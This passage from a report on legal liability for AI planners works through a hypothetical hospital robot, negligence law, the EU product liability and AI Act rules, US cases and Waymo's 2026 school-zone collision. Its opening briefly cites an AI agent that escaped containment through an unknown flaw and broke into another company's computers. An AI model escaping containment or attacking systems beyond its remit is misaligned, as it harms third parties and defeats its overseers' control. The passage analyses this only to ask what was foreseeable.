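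The method is a good way to find the people involved, but "intention" is a misleading name for what connects them to the harm. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would not have acted without the prospect of affecting that outcome. The hospital robot would have taken corridor A even if no stretcher ever used that corridor, so the robot did not intend the delay. Neither did its engineers, who only wanted fast deliveries. OpenAI presumably did not intend a break-in at another company either. Hilbert accepts that people rarely intend the harmful result, so the method depends mainly on whether they could have foreseen it.

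Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely someone describes it. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the agent's exact escape route, which relied on a flaw nobody had known about, but it could foresee that an agent told to attack computers might attack the wrong ones if the containment failed. Likewise, anyone who checked the times on the recordings could have seen that the hospital robot's model had almost no data from the day shift, even though no engineer could have named the patient whose stretcher the robot would delay.

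## Legal liability and the records a planner leaves

Suppose the delay in corridor A injures the patient on the stretcher, who then sues. In a negligence claim, the patient's lawyers must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of injury. In a product liability claim, they must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Careful engineers can still build a defective robot, so the patient might lose the negligence claim and win the product liability claim.

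A negligence claim can succeed even if nobody knew about the danger. In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) contrast rules that require "actual knowledge" of the facts with negligence rules, which hold people responsible for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. A hospital therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that its model predicted a 1% risk.

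### When relying on a forecast is negligent

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness with a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a daytime trial of the robot costs $2,000. Without it, the robot makes 30 daytime trips through corridor A before anyone notices a problem. One delay in 500 causes an injury worth $500,000, so each delay costs $1,000 on average:

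expected harm at the model's 1%: 30 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $300

expected harm at the records' 10%: 30 × 0.10 × $1,000 = $3,000

The trial is a waste of money if judged by the model's figure, but worth doing if judged by the hospital's own records. The hospital can't sensibly use the model's figure here, because the trial is meant to test that figure. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but they do ask what a careful person would have found out.

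Hand had decided an earlier case about a missed forecast. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. They had no reliable radios, so their crews never heard the storm warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but in 1932 the court held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A hospital could similarly be liable if it relied on a poor forecast when a better one was cheap to get, even if every other hospital did the same.

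A simulation that showed no danger is therefore some evidence of care, but only for the conditions it covered. If the hospital had checked the model against daytime traffic and kept monitoring it, it would have a good defence even though a patient was hurt. A simulation based on night shifts gives it almost no defence for an accident at two in the afternoon.

If a simulation showed the danger, it is very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and the fixes were cheap. The hospital would be in a similar position if its model had predicted a 10% risk and the hospital had still sent the robot down corridor A to save 30 seconds.

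A predicted danger doesn't prove negligence by itself, because every plan has some risk. A driving planner like the one built by Qu and colleagues simulates 270 manoeuvres ten times a second, which gives 2,700 possible futures every second, and some of them end in a crash. After an accident, a lawyer could pick out a simulated crash that resembles it. A court would need to know whether that prediction was for the manoeuvre the car carried out, what probability the planner assigned to the crash, and what drawbacks the alternatives had.

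Companies may run fewer simulations to avoid having embarrassing forecasts on file. Negligence law partly counters this incentive, since a company that avoided a cheap simulation is open to the same criticism as the tug owners.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot the hospital has used since 2025 generally stays under the old rules. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. A patient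 generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient may temporarily have to rely on existing national law.

The directive counts software as a product, so the robot's manufacturer and the company that supplied the world model as a component can both be liable for a bad model. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and its preamble excludes mere information. A model steering a robot fairly clearly counts as software, but a company that sold the hospital a written forecast might argue that it had supplied only information.

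A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A hospital robot will foreseeably work by day, so its maker could hardly argue that it did not expect the robot to encounter stretchers then. Showing that its engineers had been careful would not help the maker either. However, releasing a better model later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a company can fix a fault without conceding liability.

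Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data that they don't use purely for work. A patient who suffers a ten-minute delay but no injury therefore has no claim. A factory owner whose digital twin wrecks a production line has no claim under the directive either, and would have to rely on a contract or other national law.

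The hospital is not normally liable under the directive, because it only uses the robot. It could legally become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot without the maker's consent, for instance by retraining the world model in a way that changed the robot's performance and made it more dangerous. Otherwise the patient would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

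### Who has to produce the evidence

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is hard when the maker has the model and all the data. Under the directive, if the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the times of the robot's trip and the stretcher's, the court must order the maker to disclose its relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form people can understand, so a file of unexplained latent states might not be enough.

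The directive also lets courts presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove. A court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use

A further presumption applies if the product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a well-run daytime trial.

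The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a maker whose robot never recorded its forecasts has none to hand over. The patient could still try to use the presumption for complex products. The patient could also argue that the lack of a logging function breached a safety rule, but the preamble supports this only if another law required one.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

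A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. The hospital robot's maker would almost certainly fail this test, because anyone could have found the gap by checking the times on the recordings.

The defence is more likely to succeed when engineers have recorded trips at all hours, run daytime trials, and still misjudged the risk. Even then, the maker would have to prove that no available method could have exposed the problem. A company that keeps control of a product through software updates must also consider what became discoverable during that time. For instance, if researchers published a cheap test for plans that work only in the model, a maker still sending out updates would probably struggle to rely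 on what people knew at the time of sale.

The availability of the defence also varies by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A robot's maker could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable fault in Finland but not in Germany.

### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, requires the systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Developers must also design these systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limits, and deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Showing a ward manager only a polished video of the robot's trip would be a poor way to meet that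 duty.

These duties would not cover every planner in this report's examples. High-risk systems include AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI used for purposes such as recruitment, while cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules. The logs are meant for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but the Act does not expressly require them to include a planner's forecasts or rejected options.

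Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The later dates apply only if the amending law is in force, so a company should confirm that before treating its duties as postponed.

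Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Under the AI Act, a hospital could lawfully delete its logs after six months, possibly long before a patient's lawyer asks for them.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, and most claims depend on state law. In many states, someone who claims a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. As the alternative, the patient's lawyers might propose a robot that had trained on daytime recordings, or one that took corridor B by day.

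American courts have not settled whether software alone is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead, but that was a preliminary ruling in one case. The question is easier when the software is part of a physical object such as a car.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system, although the driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. The result was very different from the Tempe case, where only the operator faced criminal charges, but the Miami case was a civil one, in which a jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company.

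Records also mattered in the Tesla case, where an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla had said it could not find the data. California requires autonomous cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This data should show what the car could detect, but not what its planner expected to happen.

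### Developer, deployer, operator and hardware supplier

Zhang and colleagues argue that world models make it harder to trace a harm to one cause, because a learned picture of the surroundings sits between the sensors and the action. They do not think this removes anyone's responsibility. The developer may have chosen poor training data or a poor design. For the other parties, they suggest questions that apply easily to the hospital:

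- Did the deployer use the system outside the setting where someone had tested it? The hospital did if it ran the robot by day after testing it at night.
- Did the operator have enough information to override it? A ward manager who saw a single video probably didn't.
- Did the hardware supplier build a sensor arrangement the model could not handle? It might have mounted the camera lower than the one used for the recordings.

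Several parties may be liable at once. Under the EU directive, the patient can recover the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. The hospital's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, so the patient doesn't have to work out each party's share.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes placing responsibility as far downstream as possible, because whoever receives an output chooses whether to act on it. Under this principle, the agent is responsible for acting on the language model's advice, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. This gives owners a good reason to check what they use. But the principle is a theory of causes, not a statement of current law, and the EU directive puts the main burden upstream on the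 manufacturer. The hospital may also have no practical way to check a model whose training data it has never seen.

### What a planner should record

To sort out these questions, Zhang and colleagues want robots and other embodied systems to log what they sensed, how they interpreted it and what they did, with the time of each entry. For a planner this leaves out the step that matters most here, the forecast. In the hospital, a complete record might look like this:

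| Entry | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Camera images from 14:02 | Whether the sensors missed the stretcher |
| Inferred | No stretcher within 20 metres | Whether the robot misread good images |
| Predicted | 1% chance of a delay in A | Whether the forecast was wrong |
| Rejected | Corridor B, at 70 seconds | Whether a safer option was available, and its cost |
| Scoring | 600 seconds for each delay | Whether the designers gave the harm too little weight |
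| Version | Model, training data and settings | Which other robots have the same fault |
| Shown to a person | One video of a clear corridor | Whether the manager could have spotted the risk |
| Done | Entered corridor A | Whether the robot followed its plan |

Records of the rejected options are especially useful in a negligence case. If the log contains only the forecast of a 1% risk for corridor A, nobody can tell whether the robot had a better choice. The entry for corridor B shows that avoiding the risk would have delayed the robot by 30 seconds.

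Saving every simulated future would be impractical for some planners. A car that simulates 2,700 manoeuvres a second would produce nearly 10 million an hour. It could instead save the chosen plan, the best few alternatives, the inputs, the exact model version and the random seed (the number that determines which plans the software samples). Investigators could then run the search again and get nearly the same candidates. The company would have to keep old versions of its models, which is a burden if a model updates itself every day.

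Before the current generation of world models, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing sensor data and relevant internal information. The internal information matters for a robot like Winfield's, which sometimes turned back from one "person" in danger to help another and reached neither. A log of its danger scores would show why it turned back, which a video could not.

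Winfield and Jirotka compare their proposal with aviation, where flight recorders are useful because independent investigators read them. A robot company that holds the only copy of a log can delay handing it over or hand over only the parts that help its case. A purely reactive policy produces no forecasts or rejected options to log, which is a reason to prefer a planner for slow, consequential decisions even when a policy performs equally well.

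More logging also means more surveillance. The hospital robot's camera images include patients and staff who have nothing to do with any accident. One compromise is to overwrite the images after a short time unless there is an incident, and to keep the forecasts and scores for longer. This works for a collision, which people notice at once, but less well for a late delivery of medicine whose effects appear weeks later.

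### Waymo's collision in Santa Monica

Companies can also run simulations after an accident to argue about what would have happened otherwise. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and a school camera. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

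According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Citing its peer-reviewed model, Waymo said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. It said the difference demonstrated the car's "material safety benefit".

If the figure is right, the difference matters, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. But the difference in speed depends on a very small difference in timing. If the car and the human both braked at 0.8 g, a typical hard stop on a dry road, the human would have started braking only about 0.27 seconds later than the car. A human who braked a tenth of a second sooner than the model assumed would have hit her at about 12 mph instead of 14. Waymo's announcement gives the figure without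 a range.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that Waymo's model measures how quickly a driver reacts once the child is visible, but leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down because children were arriving at school. He connects this with negligence, since a driver can react perfectly and still be at fault for failing to respond to an obvious risk beforehand.

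Waymo's own figures show how much this matters. For constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance:

17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

A car that started braking at the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below about 15.9 mph. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit, and at 15 mph the Waymo car would have stopped in time. With the slower reaction that Waymo assumed for a human driver, the car would have stopped in time from just under 12 mph. These are rough estimates, because real braking takes a moment to build up and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. But they show that starting speed can matter more than the difference in reaction time.

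So the car may well have reacted better than a human and still have been driving too fast for the situation. People also disagree about which human to use in the comparison. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs an autonomous-vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many human drivers don't. This is a fair point about what would happen if ordinary drivers replaced the robotaxis, but it is a weaker defence against a negligence claim, because courts compare a driver with a reasonably careful one rather than a typical one.

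In June, Waymo introduced a new model of a human driver that could address part of Koopman's objection. Waymo (2026) says the model can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts before they arise. In effect, it is a planning agent with a world model. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulated driver predicts what other vehicles might do, samples its own possible manoeuvres with the cross-entropy method and chooses the one with the best predicted result. It initially predicts that others will obey the rules of the road, because a driver who expected every car to swerve would be too cautious.

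That assumption would need particular care outside a school. If the simulated driver expects children to stay out of the road, it has little reason to slow down, and if it expects one to run out, it may slow to a crawl. The driver's preferred speed is also an input to the model. Whoever chooses these settings could largely determine whether the robotaxi looks careful. Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three situations: a vehicle braking ahead, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane, and a vehicle pulling out at a junction. The model closely matched the human data, including in the third situation, which the researchers had not used to fit it. None of the situations involved a pedestrian. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo.

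A court should therefore treat this kind of simulation like any other model and ask whether it is valid for the question being decided. Waymo's original model can support a claim about braking after the girl appeared, but not the broader claim that a careful driver would have hurt her more. Letting both sides run the simulation with other starting speeds and reaction times would help. Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should also share its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

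US investigators are also examining how the car drove before the collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an inquiry on 28 January. Its main question, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time of day and the children nearby. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that both the NHTSA and NTSB investigations were still open in June. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in September, so no official finding yet supports or rejects Waymo's comparison. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported a further NHTSA query in November, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles but concerns school buses, not this collision.

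The car's predictions before the girl appeared may be the most useful evidence. If its records show that it gave some probability to a child stepping out from the queue, investigators can ask why it still scored 17 mph as the best speed. If the records contain no such prediction, the car had no forecast of that danger to act on, however fast it could brake.
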